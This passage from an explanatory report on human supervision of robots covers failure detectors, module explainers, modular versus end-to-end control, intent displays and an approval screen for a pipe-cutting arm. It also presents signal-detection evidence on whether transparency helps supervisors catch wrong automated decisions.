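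To decide whether an alarm is worth acting on, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping still saves more than it costs:

acceptable rate = (failures ÷ successes) × share of failures detected × (cost saved per detected failure ÷ extra cost per false alarm)

With savings and losses measured in resets, the formula gives 0.159 × 0.879 × (0.090 ÷ 1.24), or about 1%. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was seven times higher, so stopping and resetting after each alarm was worse than ignoring them all. But in these tests, a correct alarm saved only the rest of an attempt that would have failed. Suppose one cut in 100 is wrong, the monitor catches 88% of these, each prevented spill saves 500 minutes of cleaning, and each false alarm wastes two minutes. The formula then gives more than 100%, so even stopping before every correct cut would be worthwhile.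 This is another reason to always ask before a cut, provided the alarm comes before the blade touches the pipe.

Other detectors use signs besides a lack of movement. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals. One warns earlier but less accurately, and is good at catching endless retries and movements that do not suit the scene. The other is more accurate overall, but only the combination was reliable across tasks. Thresholds may also transfer poorly to new runs. In *RESCUE*, a detector that used the VLA's activations had a false-alarm rate of 26.5%, against a target of 5%.

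### A separate explainer for each module

When a robot combines several kinds of software, a supervisor who asks "Why did you stop?" may not know which part was responsible. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave each module of a home-assistance robot its own explainer. For example, the planner's explainer used a language model, while another used a causal model to explain why the robot had failed to get help from a person. A selector chose which explainer should answer. If a skill had failed or the plan was invalid, it picked the matching explainer automatically. Otherwise, a language model chose one based on the question.

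The researchers created 20 situations, such as blocked routes and faulty plans. They gave the robot three versions of the instruction in each situation and asked three questions about each run, for a total of 180 cases. They compared HEXAR with a single language model that received the same information, and with a system that ran every explainer and merged the answers.

| | HEXAR | All explainers, merged | Single language model |
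|---|---|---|---|
| Identified the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included a false statement | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Right cause and no false statement | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.73 s | 10.05 s | 7.86 s |

More information often made the answer worse. When the robot could not move because it was plugged into its charger, HEXAR gave only that reason, while the merged answer also blamed a nonexistent mistake in the plan. The time saved is also useful, since ten seconds would be over a third of the 28 seconds a typical veto took in the earlier example.

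The selector chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 cases. In the exception, the planner had left out a trip to the living room, and the question was why the robot had not gone there. The selector chose the navigation explainer, which did not have the answer.

HEXAR would be less help with the misread gauge. No skill has failed and the plan is valid, so the selector has to rely on the supervisor's question. Some of the test situations involved poor perception, such as an unsteady detection of a person, but the robot's data contained signs of the problem. There is no such sign when the network reads a gauge as zero with high confidence. The evaluation covered only one robot, and three of the paper's authors judged the answers, without knowing which system had produced each one. The researchers left it to later studies to test whether the explanations help users.

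### Why a traceable decision can be wrong

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents TRACE, which records how each decision follows from sensor data. In one example, a simulated warehouse robot detects a worker 1.5 metres away and stops. The record lists, in order, the laser scan, the detected person, the distance, the collision risk and the decision. It also shows that the robot would have slowed down instead of stopping if the worker had been at least 2 metres away.

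Temel's main measure is

evidence traceability = factors with a recorded link to a sensor reading ÷ all factors in the decision

TRACE averaged 98.6% over 500 simulated decision cycles and added about 0.12 milliseconds to each. Temel deliberately broke some of the records in the simulation, including 3% of the links to evidence, so the result depends heavily on the chosen failure rates. The much lower figures for other explanation methods are estimates based on their design, because Temel did not run them.

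The measure counts links and does not test whether the readings or conclusions are true. Suppose the decision to cut pipe 14 depends on three factors: the pipe blocks the path, line 3 is empty and the clamp is closed. If each factor has a recorded link to a sensor, traceability is 100%, even if the gauge is stuck and the pipe is full. Traceability would fall to 67% if the software lost the link for the clamp, though the cut could still be safe.

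A supervisor can still use the record, like a BDI agent's log, as a list of things to check.

### Modular design or end-to-end learning?

Most of these checks need a robot with separate parts. In end-to-end learning, a single network such as a VLA does the whole job.

Barták argues for keeping an explicit model, because neural systems can be confidently wrong outside their training data and offer no guarantees. His preferred method is hierarchical planning, in which engineers describe how large tasks break down into smaller ones:

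```
clear path to tank
  make line 3 safe
    close valve 3
    drain line 3
  remove pipe 14
    clamp pipe 14
    cut pipe 14
```

Software can check that each action in a plan is possible at the point where it occurs and that the whole plan fits an allowed breakdown of the task into steps. The breakdown shows why each action is included. If a plan left out the required action "drain line 3", the software would reject it and look for the smallest set of additions and deletions that would make it valid.

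Barták acknowledges two weaknesses besides the expert work needed to write the model. The breakdown limits how the robot can respond to situations the engineers did not foresee, and there is no formal definition of a correct model.

Barták also cites a 2023 study as evidence that neural methods are poor at planning, but that evidence is out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that the best language models have caught up with symbolic planners. This weakens the case for using symbolic planners to find plans, but not the case for explicit plans, since software can check a language model's plan against the same rules a symbolic planner uses.

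The case for end-to-end learning is that information gets lost between modules. A planner that models a banana as a filled-in shape has discarded the curve that it needed for the grasp. A learned controller can use the whole image and correct its movement as it goes. Results that Li and colleagues collected show strengths on both sides:

| Test | Modular system | End-to-end system |
|---|---|---|
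| New goals in familiar scenes | 67% and 96% (two systems) | 11% to 61% |
| Objects in new positions | 77% | 25% |
| Long tasks | 17.4% | 0.3% |
| Familiar tasks, mainly with new object placements | 68.7% | 94.3% |
| Eight familiar tasks | 52.4% | 65.0% |
| Opening and closing drawers | 40.3% | 59.7% |

These are success rates in simulation, from different studies. Modular systems did better when the goal or the sequence of steps changed, and end-to-end systems often did better on tasks close to their training. For the first row, earlier papers reported scores of 0% to 1% for end-to-end systems, but the test software had given them the old instruction and scored them on the new goal. The figures above come from a rerun with the right instruction. The comparison in that row still needs care because the modular systems had also practised the tasks from other starting positions.

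Combining symbolic decisions with neural perception and movement often works better than using either alone. In one comparison, adding a planning agent to a VLA raised success from 50.0% to 82.4%. *SkipVLA* (2026), which lets classical planning take over some of a VLA's steps, improved success on all three of its real-world tasks and cut computing energy by 29% to 52%. *NS-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) raised success on a real robot from 40% to 60% by making a VLA follow an explicit sequence of steps. On one standard set of familiar tasks, however, a VLA alone did slightly better than a hybrid, at 97% against 96%.

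Robots controlled by written programs used to struggle with physical contact, but newer language models have changed that. On a simulated task of fitting a nut, one such system succeeded 9% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and 100% with Opus 5.5. In another system, Opus 5.5 controlled real robot arms through code and succeeded in 104 of 108 trials, compared with 30 for π0.5.

Most of these modular systems use code or commands from a language model rather than the handwritten hierarchies that Barták proposes, so they support his case for explicit steps more than his case for a particular kind of planner. Like the tool calls from Google's planner, the code records the model's commands but not the reasons for them.

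For the pipe-cutting arm, the results give little reason to let one network both choose the pipe and guide the saw. The choice of pipe changes from job to job, and modular systems handle such decisions well. It is also the decision the supervisor most needs to inspect. A learned controller can still handle the rust and awkward angles, as long as the arm measures the blade's position before it starts to cut.

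## Displays that show intentions and reasons in real time

A BDI agent's log, a VLA's written reasoning and a runtime monitor's alarm can help a supervisor only if the display presents the important information before the robot takes a critical action, such as starting a saw. Engineers can convey this information with lights, sounds, words, drawings on a map or camera image, augmented reality or the robot's own movement.

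### What each channel can carry

The reading times below are rough estimates.

| Channel | What it can carry for the arm | Reading time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or tone | "Working", "needs a decision", "fault" | Under a second | Few meanings, which people have to learn |
| Short text or speech | The action, a reason, a number | A few seconds per sentence | Takes longer as reasons are added |
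| Path on a map or camera picture | Where the saw will go | A second or two | Gives no reasons |
| Augmented reality | The same path, at its real position in the room | A second or two | Can hide or distract from real objects |
| The robot's own motion | Which object it is heading for | As long as the movement takes | Someone has to be watching |

*Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these channels on one robot. The researchers showed 210 people short videos of a four-legged robot and asked what it would do next. With no signal, people guessed correctly about 14% of the time. Body movements such as leaning raised this to 44%, lights to 58%, speech to 82% and text to 88%.

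The text and speech named the action, for example "TURNING LEFT", so their lead is not surprising. Adding a second matching signal to the lights, speech or text did not improve accuracy. Body movements tripled accuracy, but viewers were slightly less confident than with no signal (4.2 against 4.7 out of 7). The study used online videos, so it may overstate how well text and speech would work in a noisy building.

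Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues (2026) tested that difference in *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication*. They showed the same five messages to 100 people online and 139 visitors to a Munich museum. A wheeled robot gave each message either with coloured lights or through a small humanoid mounted on top, which mostly combined speech and gestures. People found the humanoid's messages easier to interpret. Both methods did worse in the museum, especially the lights. One reason may be that the lights pulsed red for both an internal error and a blocked path. Schreiter and colleagues recommend lights for simple status and richer signals for intentions. On the arm's console, a lamp could therefore mean "needs a decision", and words and pictures could explain what the decision is.

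An outline on the camera picture shows which pipe the arm will cut more clearly than the words "pipe 14", which help only if the supervisor knows which pipe that is. The software should also draw the blade's measured position, because a picture showing only the planner's choice will mark pipe 14 even when the saw is against pipe 15. The drawing must line up with the picture, since the outline could fall on the wrong pipe if someone has knocked the camera.

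*ReachVox* (2025) describes an earlier study that compared three ways to draw an arm's planned movement: a path, a preview of the moving arm, and the volume it would pass through. For the pipe-cutting arm, a path would show where the blade will go but not whether the elbow will hit something. The volume would show that, but it could cover the pipes behind it. It therefore makes sense to show the volume as the arm approaches the pipe and switch to a thin line for the cut.

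### Legible motion

Suppose pipes 14 and 15 are 20 centimetres apart, with pipe 14 on the left, and the saw starts 50 centimetres in front of them, midway between the two. The most efficient path to pipe 14 is a straight line, but at first an observer can't tell which pipe the saw is heading for. If the saw swings out to the left, the observer can rule out pipe 15 sooner.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave this difference a mathematical form. Predictable motion matches what people expect when they already know the goal. Legible motion lets people who do not know the goal infer it early. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the calculation in full. Their model assumes that observers expect efficient movement, so a goal becomes less likely as the path becomes more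 of a detour for reaching it:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−detour for G)

detour for G = cost so far + lowest cost from here to G − lowest cost from the start to G

P(G) is how likely goal G seemed before the robot moved, and the cost can simply be the distance travelled. The legibility of a path is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal G*, with more weight on the early part:

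legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

One common weight is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total time. The table applies the formulas to the two pipes. It measures cost in decimetres and approximates the score from three points, weighted 3, 2 and 1. The curved path passes 15 centimetres left of centre at the halfway point.

| | Straight path | Curved path |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of pipe 14, a quarter of the way | 53% | 59% |
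| Halfway | 59% | 73% |
| Three quarters of the way | 71% | 79% |
| Legibility | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Length | 51.0 cm | 54.6 cm |

Legible motion had a small but measurable effect on how well people inferred a goal. Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to judge how predictable or legible the movements of a dot, a robot and a human were. In the legibility test, viewers stopped a video when they thought they knew the goal. Correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came, and wrong guesses scored zero. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, and the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

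Exaggerating a robot's path helps only up to a point. In a second experiment with 297 usable answers, scores rose as the path became more exaggerated, then levelled off. Researchers then showed 90 people the first half of a path. Those who saw the most extreme version were less confident about the goal than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think the robot was heading for neither object.

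Researchers still use this measure, for example in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), but it has serious limits for the arm. If pipe 14 stands between pipes 13 and 15, swinging either way suggests the wrong pipe, so the straight path is already the most legible. Dragan and Srinivasa also found that a legible path can pass closer to an obstacle than people expect, which is not worth the risk with a saw. Nor can the supervisor tell from the movement why the robot chose the cut. In *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024), explanations had a much larger effect on how transparent people rated a robot than legible behaviour did (partial η² of 0.18 against 0.03, where 0 means no effect). Legible motion is useful during the approach if it reduces clearance only slightly, but it cannot replace an approval request.

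### A live view of the robot's plan

Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson at the University of Bath built ABOD3, a program that displays which parts of a robot's plan are active (*Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, 2017). It draws the plan as a tree. Each element flashes when the robot's planner calls it, glows according to how often the planner has called it, and then gradually fades. The user can hide lower branches.

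In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether a real-time display helped people understand a small tracked robot that searched an enclosure for humans. The robot's plan had six top-level goals, called drives, including detecting a human, avoiding obstacles and sleeping to save its battery, and the display showed mainly these. One group watched only the robot, while the other also saw the display. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing and why, and a researcher who did not know which group each person was in marked the answers.

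| | Robot only | Robot and live plan |
|---|---|---|
| Video, 45 people: accuracy out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| In person, 55 people: accuracy out of 6 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Video: said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% |
| In person: said they understood the robot's objective | 50% | 89% |

Accuracy nearly doubled in both experiments, although nobody had explained the display. But a score of 3.5 out of 6 still means many mistakes. Some participants with science or engineering degrees thought the robot was making a 3D map or looking for colours. In the video experiment, people who saw the plan were much more accurate but hardly more likely to say they understood the robot. Asking supervisors whether they understand a display is therefore a poor way to test it.

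These participants were mostly newcomers describing a harmless robot. A trained supervisor would already know the arm's goals, so the display might help less. The participants also did not have to predict the next action or stop a wrong one.

A robot can speak its active plan steps when nobody can look at a screen. Wortham and Rogers, in *The Muttering Robot*, found that this improved understanding about as much as the visual display had. Theodorou and colleagues point out that a planner may call thousands of plan elements a minute, so the robot could not speak every one. The arm could say "clamping pipe 14" when that step starts, without reading out each check.

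A written list of upcoming steps can help too. In *SHRIMP* (2026), people rated a household robot as more transparent when they could see and edit its plan than when they could not see it. It is unclear how much of the difference came from seeing the plan and how much from being able to edit it.

### Tests of augmented reality

Augmented reality (AR) glasses draw the robot's position or path over the wearer's view of the room. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), people rated a headset higher (5.28) than a monitor (3.38) or no display (4.06) for helping them predict a robot arm's collisions. These ratings are opinions, but newer studies have measured what people actually knew.

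Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, gave 15 people AR glasses and another 15 a phone that showed the same information. Participants walked through a cluttered room, solving word puzzles at places that a robot dog had found. The glasses showed a red sphere above the robot, visible through obstacles, and arrows on the floor for the next 4.5 metres of its path. The phone showed the same path on a map. The researchers stopped the task three times, each time blanking the view and asking participants about the robot and the surroundings.

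At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with glasses knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The glasses gave no reliable advantage when people had to say where the robot would go next or whether it could hit them. They also did not help people notice hazards such as a toy car crossing their path. Eye tracking showed that people with glasses looked less at the map, but used that time to look at the virtual drawings instead of the room. With only 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

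AR was more useful for showing what a robot could not see. In *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality* (2025), 41 people asked a robot to hand them objects. Without an indicator of the robot's field of view, 66% of their requests were for objects it could see. The most accurate of four AR designs, which placed virtual blocks in the task area, raised this to 95%, but its average completion time was 11.4 seconds, compared with 9.6 with no indicator. The fastest design averaged 6.6 seconds and reached 81%.

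The arm's supervisor works from another building, so the glasses would add little, but the same drawings can go on the camera picture. One could shade the stretch of pipe beyond valve 3, where there is no sensor, and another could show how hard the saw is about to press. *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation* (2026) tested a similar idea with 17 people operating a remote arm. Many such arms behave as if a spring connected them to a target position, so they press harder when the target lies further inside an object. Drawing the hidden target made lifting tasks 24% faster but made no difference to sliding tasks.

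### What to put on the screen

Researchers have tested some parts of a good approval screen much better than others.

| Choice | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Put the consequence first and give detail on request | A hurried supervisor still sees what could go wrong | Theodorou and colleagues advise hiding detail until the user wants it. The order is untested advice |
| Put the camera picture beside the belief drawn from it | The supervisor can spot a misread gauge | Advised. Lu and colleagues' display does this, but they reported no operator trial |
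| Show the strongest rejected alternative | The supervisor can see what refusing would cost | Winikoff tested contrastive explanations for trust and preference, not for catching errors |
| State what is unknown | The supervisor knows what to check | Tested for a robot's field of view, not for approval requests |
| Make accepting and refusing equally easy | Convenience should not favour approval | Advised only |

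The display should also be concise. *A transparency-based action model implemented in a robotic physical trainer* (2024) recommends telling the operator what is needed as briefly as possible.

### An approval screen for pipe 14

The screen below puts these choices together, with invented readings.

```
ARM 2: CUT PIPE 14?       Blade off. The arm will wait for your answer.

IF WRONG   Liquid from line 3 escapes. The cut cannot be undone.
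EXPECTED   Cut section drops into tray. Less than 0.2 litres escapes.

+------------------------------+  +------------------------------+
| LIVE CAMERA                  |  | GAUGE 3                      |
| [pipe 14 outlined, measured  |  | [photo of the dial]          |
|  blade position and cut line |  | Software reads: 0 bar        |
|  drawn on the picture]       |  | Belief: line 3 is empty      |
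| Picture age: 0.6 s           |  | Reading unchanged for 6 days |
+------------------------------+  +------------------------------+

Before a robot acts on pipe 14, a display can show its supervisor the reason, what is unknown, and an alternative. The reason is that the pipe blocks the shortest route to the tank. No sensor covers the pipe beyond valve 3, and the report that valve 3 is shut comes from the log and is 14 hours old. The alternative is to leave the pipe alone and take a longer route, which takes 31 minutes instead of 22.

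[ APPROVE CUT ]     [ REFUSE CUT ]     [ REQUEST A TEST HOLE ]

More: all conditions tested | sensor history | try "what if?"
```

The screen gives the supervisor several chances to find a mistake. If the saw has drifted to pipe 15, the blade will be outside the outline. The photo of the dial and the age of the reading can reveal a misread or stuck gauge. The supervisor may also see how old the valve log entry is and remember that the night shift found a leak later.

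The display would not expose every mistake. If an old plant drawing puts pipe 14 on the wrong line, gauge 3 may correctly read zero while the pipe is full. The list of conditions should therefore include the drawing's date and how the software matched the pipe to the line. The "What if?" option starts a dry run like the one Luckcuck and colleagues proposed.

The text above the buttons is about 100 words, which takes 25 seconds to read at four words a second. That is acceptable for an approval request, which can wait. The first three lines take about nine seconds, so for a veto window the screen should show only those lines, the camera picture, the countdown and buttons to stop or hold the action.

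The supervisor approves or refuses with one click, using buttons of the same size. Neither is selected in advance, and the supervisor can add a reason for refusing later. If refusing required filling in a form first, a busy supervisor would have a reason to approve doubtful cuts. The longer route also makes it easier to refuse, because the arm can take it instead. A test hole could also release liquid, so choosing it should open a separate request that states its risks.

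### Network delay and old data

A remote supervisor always sees the past. Alonso and de la Puente note that delays in the connection can degrade an operator's perception of the remote environment. Delay also reduces the time left to stop a movement:

distance travelled = speed × (picture delay + reaction time + command delay + stopping time)

Suppose the arm moves at 5 centimetres a second, the picture is one second old, the supervisor takes two seconds to react, the command takes one second to arrive and the arm needs half a second to stop. The arm will travel 5 × 4.5 = 22.5 centimetres after the moment shown in the picture, which is more than the distance between the two pipes. Slowing the approach would shorten this distance, and pausing before the cut removes the problem for the most dangerous step.

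Frozen video is hard to notice when a saw is stationary, because the live picture and the old one look the same. The display should show how long ago the camera took the picture, not how long ago it reached the console. Each type of information needs its own age limit. A reading of the blade's position may be too old after two seconds, while a valve inspection may stay useful until someone next operates the valve.

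When an essential item passes its limit, the screen should grey it out and disable approval until new data arrive. The supervisor should still be able to refuse. This exception to making approval and refusal equally easy is justified because refusing leaves the blade off.

The approval message should also contain the request's identifier and the readings the supervisor saw. The arm can then compare those readings with its current ones before it starts the blade, and request approval again if they differ.

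### One supervisor and several robots

Four full approval screens side by side would be unreadable. Theodorou and colleagues suggest that an overview of many robots could show them as a single entity with average values. That may suit a swarm doing one job, but an average would hide the one arm about to cut a full pipe. An overview for critical actions should give each robot its own line:

| Arm | What is happening | Time | If nobody answers |
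|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wants to withdraw an overheated saw | 50 s left to veto | It withdraws the saw |
| 3 | Connection lost | Last data 12 s ago | It should stop in a safe state |
| 2 | Wants to cut pipe 14 | Has waited 40 s | It holds still |
| 1 | Moving its camera | No decision needed | It continues |

Arm 4 comes first on the list, even if its message arrived last, because it will act without waiting for the supervisor's answer. Arm 2 can wait safely. Arm 3 must stay on the list even though it sends no messages, because the supervisor could otherwise assume it needs no attention. A single tone is enough to signal new decisions, since spoken messages from four arms at once would be hard to follow.

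Selecting a line opens that arm's approval screen, which always shows the arm's name and camera picture in the same place. A new request should never replace the open one. If it did, a supervisor about to approve a camera movement on arm 1 could click a moment too late and approve arm 2's cut.

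## Whether transparency helps supervisors catch wrong decisions

A clear approval screen gives the supervisor a chance to notice that the software has misread a gauge. Researchers have mostly studied whether people catch such errors by using computer decision aids rather than robots. The aid recommends an option, the participant accepts or refuses it, and the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In these experiments, seeing the aid's reasoning usually helps people accept good recommendations, but it is much less reliable in helping them refuse bad ones.

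### Four possible outcomes

Every answer to an approval request falls into one of four groups:

| | Proposed action is right | Proposed action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor approves | Hit | Missed error |
| Supervisor refuses | Needless refusal | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of right actions that the supervisor approves. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong actions that the supervisor refuses. Counting all mistakes together hides the difference between the two. Suppose two supervisors each receive 100 requests to cut a pipe, 20 of them wrong:

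| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 76 of 80 (0.95) | 60 of 80 (0.75) |
| Correct rejection rate | 10 of 20 (0.50) | 18 of 20 (0.90) |
| Total mistakes | 14 | 22 |
| Wrong cuts approved | 10 | 2 |

Supervisor A makes fewer mistakes but lets through five times as many wrong cuts. Researchers separate two things that produce such results. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person tells right actions from wrong ones. Bias, written c, is how far the person leans towards one answer:

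d′ = z(hit rate) − z(share of wrong actions approved)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(share of wrong actions approved)]

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A negative c means the supervisor leans towards approving. Supervisor A has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of −0.82, and B has a d′ of 1.96 and a c of 0.30. B's higher d′ means B is better at telling the cuts apart, and B's higher c means B is also more inclined to refuse.

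### An experiment with uninhabited vehicles

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, gave 131 students 200 missions each. In each mission, the student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles that could travel by air, land or sea. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions along the route, such as rain. A decision aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

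The display showed the weight the aid gave each factor in every mission. In half of the missions, it also showed the aid's calculations as bar graphs, which covered all three levels of the SAT model. If the aid had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. The researchers also put harmless errors into some correct recommendations, so students could not simply refuse any recommendation that looked odd.

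These are the results for the 64 students who saw no information about the aid's confidence:

| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |

(One summary table in the paper appears to swap the hit rates, but the text and the detailed results agree with the figures above.)

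With more detail, the students were faster and better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They were also more inclined to agree with the aid, so they rejected wrong recommendations at almost the same rate as they did with less detail. If their ability to tell the two apart had improved by the same amount without this added tendency to agree, their correct rejection rate would have been about 0.77, according to the formulas.

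The students could also work out the better vehicle from the map, which may be why they caught 72% of the errors without seeing the aid's calculations. In 20 practice missions with no aid, they had chosen correctly about 83% of the time. The graphs may have mainly reassured them when the aid agreed with their own view.

### What the rates mean for 1,000 actions

Suppose a supervisor performs like these students on 1,000 proposed actions, 250 of them wrong:

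| | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions approved | 637 | 682 |
| Right actions refused | 113 | 68 |
| Wrong actions refused | 180 | 182 |
| Wrong actions approved | 70 | 68 |

Overall accuracy rises from about 82% to 86%, nearly all because the supervisor makes 45 fewer needless refusals. Avoiding these is useful if a refusal sends the arm on a longer route. But the supervisor still approves about 70 wrong actions, so a designer who looked only at accuracy would overestimate how much the display improved safety.

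The students also had an advantage many supervisors lack, because the software told them after each mission whether the aid had been right. For example, if a supervisor refuses to let a robot cut a pipe, nobody may ever learn whether the pipe was full.

### Confidence labels

The other 67 students saw a label on each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the aid was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Both labels were accurate, yet these students did no better overall than those without labels. When the display showed more detail, their hit rate was 0.91 and their correct rejection rate was 0.73, the same rates as for students without labels.

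Participants did use the labels. Across both displays, they refused 74% of wrong recommendations marked "somewhat confident" but only 64% of those marked "highly confident". They also accepted fewer of the right recommendations when the label was lower. The labels therefore changed which errors they made without reducing the total, and more detail about the aid's reasoning did not change this. If a stuck gauge led the arm's software to report high confidence in a wrong decision, that figure would discourage the supervisor from checking when a check was most needed.

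Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, also found no benefit from confidence figures. Fifty-six students steered a simulated ship away from collisions using an aid, and half saw its confidence as a percentage. Those who saw the figures followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

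The figures in that experiment were a poor guide, however. Confidence varied much less than the aid's real accuracy:

| Problems | Confidence shown | Turn advice that was right | Advice followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% | 81% |
| Medium | 70–74% | 73% | 73% |
| Hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64% |

Participants already followed the aid less often on hard problems, so a figure that fell by about ten points added little to what they could see for themselves.

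Confidence information has worked better when low confidence meant that the advice was probably wrong. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on an aircraft. High-confidence advice was right 89% of the time, and low-confidence advice only 25%. Pilots who saw the confidence level were less likely to follow bad advice. Some refused all low-confidence advice, which was sensible when only 25% of it was right. When low-confidence advice is right 60% of the time, accepting it is still the better choice, so the label alone doesn't justify refusing it.

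A robot's designers should therefore check how often its low-confidence actions are wrong before they show supervisors the confidence figure. If most of these actions are right, the supervisor needs to know what the software is unsure about, such as the stretch of pipe beyond valve 3.

### Advice that is nearly always right

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking it, and it gets worse when the machine has a good record. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a paper on software that warns doctors about prescribing errors, points out that more accurate systems leave people less able to notice the errors that remain.

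In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people and a similar vehicle task. The aid was reliable in either 65% or 90% of missions. One version of the display showed the aid's final scores, and another also showed how it had calculated them.

When people saw only the final scores, those using the less reliable aid had a lower hit rate than those using the more reliable one. The detailed display, which showed the calculations, removed this difference because people could see when the less reliable aid had got a particular mission right.

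People with the detailed display still had a lower correct rejection rate with the more reliable aid (0.65) than with the less reliable one (0.76). Gegoff and colleagues think people examined the calculations less closely when the aid had a good record, but the study did not track where people looked.

The evidence for the drop is weaker than the evidence for the improvement in hits. The drop appeared in a planned comparison, but the broader analysis found no reliable effect on correct rejections. Each person with the 90% aid also had at most 12 unreliable missions, and the recommended vehicle was still the right one in some of those. The extra detail did not cause the misses, because people who saw only the final scores rejected about as many wrong recommendations from the reliable aid (0.67).

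### When only 10 actions in 1,000 are wrong

A robot fit to cut pipes should be wrong far less often than one time in ten. If 10 of 1,000 proposed cuts were wrong, a supervisor with a correct rejection rate of 0.65 would approve three or four of the wrong ones. The real number could be higher, because supervisors may miss more errors when errors are rare, and errors were more common than this in all of these vehicle experiments.

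Research on visual search, such as looking for a weapon in X-rays of luggage, gives a reason to expect this. People miss a target more often when it seldom appears. *Signal detection theory*, the source of d′ and c, shows that this can happen even if the person's eyesight and skill stay the same. A supervisor who weighs the costs should approve an action when

strength of evidence that it is right > (share wrong × cost of approving a wrong action) ÷ (share right × cost of refusing a right one)

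The strength of evidence is the probability that the supervisor would see this screen if the cut were right, divided by the probability if it were wrong. If approving a wrong cut and rejecting a right one are equally bad, the threshold for approval is 10 ÷ 990, or 1/99. The supervisor should then approve unless the screen is at least 99 times as likely to appear for a wrong cut as for a right one.

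The table applies this to a supervisor with a d′ of 1.95, calculated from the students' average rates with more detail. It assumes the usual bell-curve model.

| How the supervisor decides | Right cuts refused, of 990 | Wrong cuts approved, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| As the students did when 25% were wrong | 89 | 3 |
| To make as few mistakes as possible | Fewer than 1 | 9 |
| As if approving a wrong cut were 99 times as costly | 163 | 2 |

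In the first row, about 12 of every 13 refusals are needless. A supervisor who keeps finding that refused cuts were fine has good reason to refuse less often, and gradually becomes more like the supervisor in the second row, who is right more than 99% of the time but approves nine of the ten wrong cuts.

Moving from the second row to the third adds about 160 refusals and prevents seven or eight wrong cuts. If each extra refusal adds nine minutes, as the longer route round pipe 14 did, together they add about 24 hours. If each wrong cut would have caused a spill that took 500 minutes to clean up, preventing them saves about 62 hours, not counting any harm to people. Managers who want supervisors to behave as in the third row should not judge them on their total number of mistakes or on how quickly they clear requests.

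Showing the supervisor better evidence helps in every row of the table, because it raises d′, the supervisor's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones. A second gauge that shows a different reading from the first could help far more than a fuller explanation of how the software read the first.

### Time pressure

More detail made the students decide faster in both vehicle experiments. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, correct decisions took 13.5 seconds with the detailed display and 18.0 seconds without it. They suggest that decisions were faster because their display used symbols and graphs, while the displays in earlier studies that found slower decisions had a lot of text.

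But these participants had time to spare, with a limit of 60 seconds in one experiment and 25 in the other. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which more detail did not protect people from the harmful effects of severe time pressure or of doing a second task at the same time. A person supervising four robot arms will often face both.

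Professionals may need longer to understand a machine's reasons. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues showed 34 ship navigators 16 traffic situations handled by an automatic collision-avoidance system. More transparency helped the navigators understand the situation without adding to their mental workload. However, they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning, and the researchers advise caution where time is critical.

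That supports leaving most of the reasons off the screen during a short veto window.

### Why the reviews disagree

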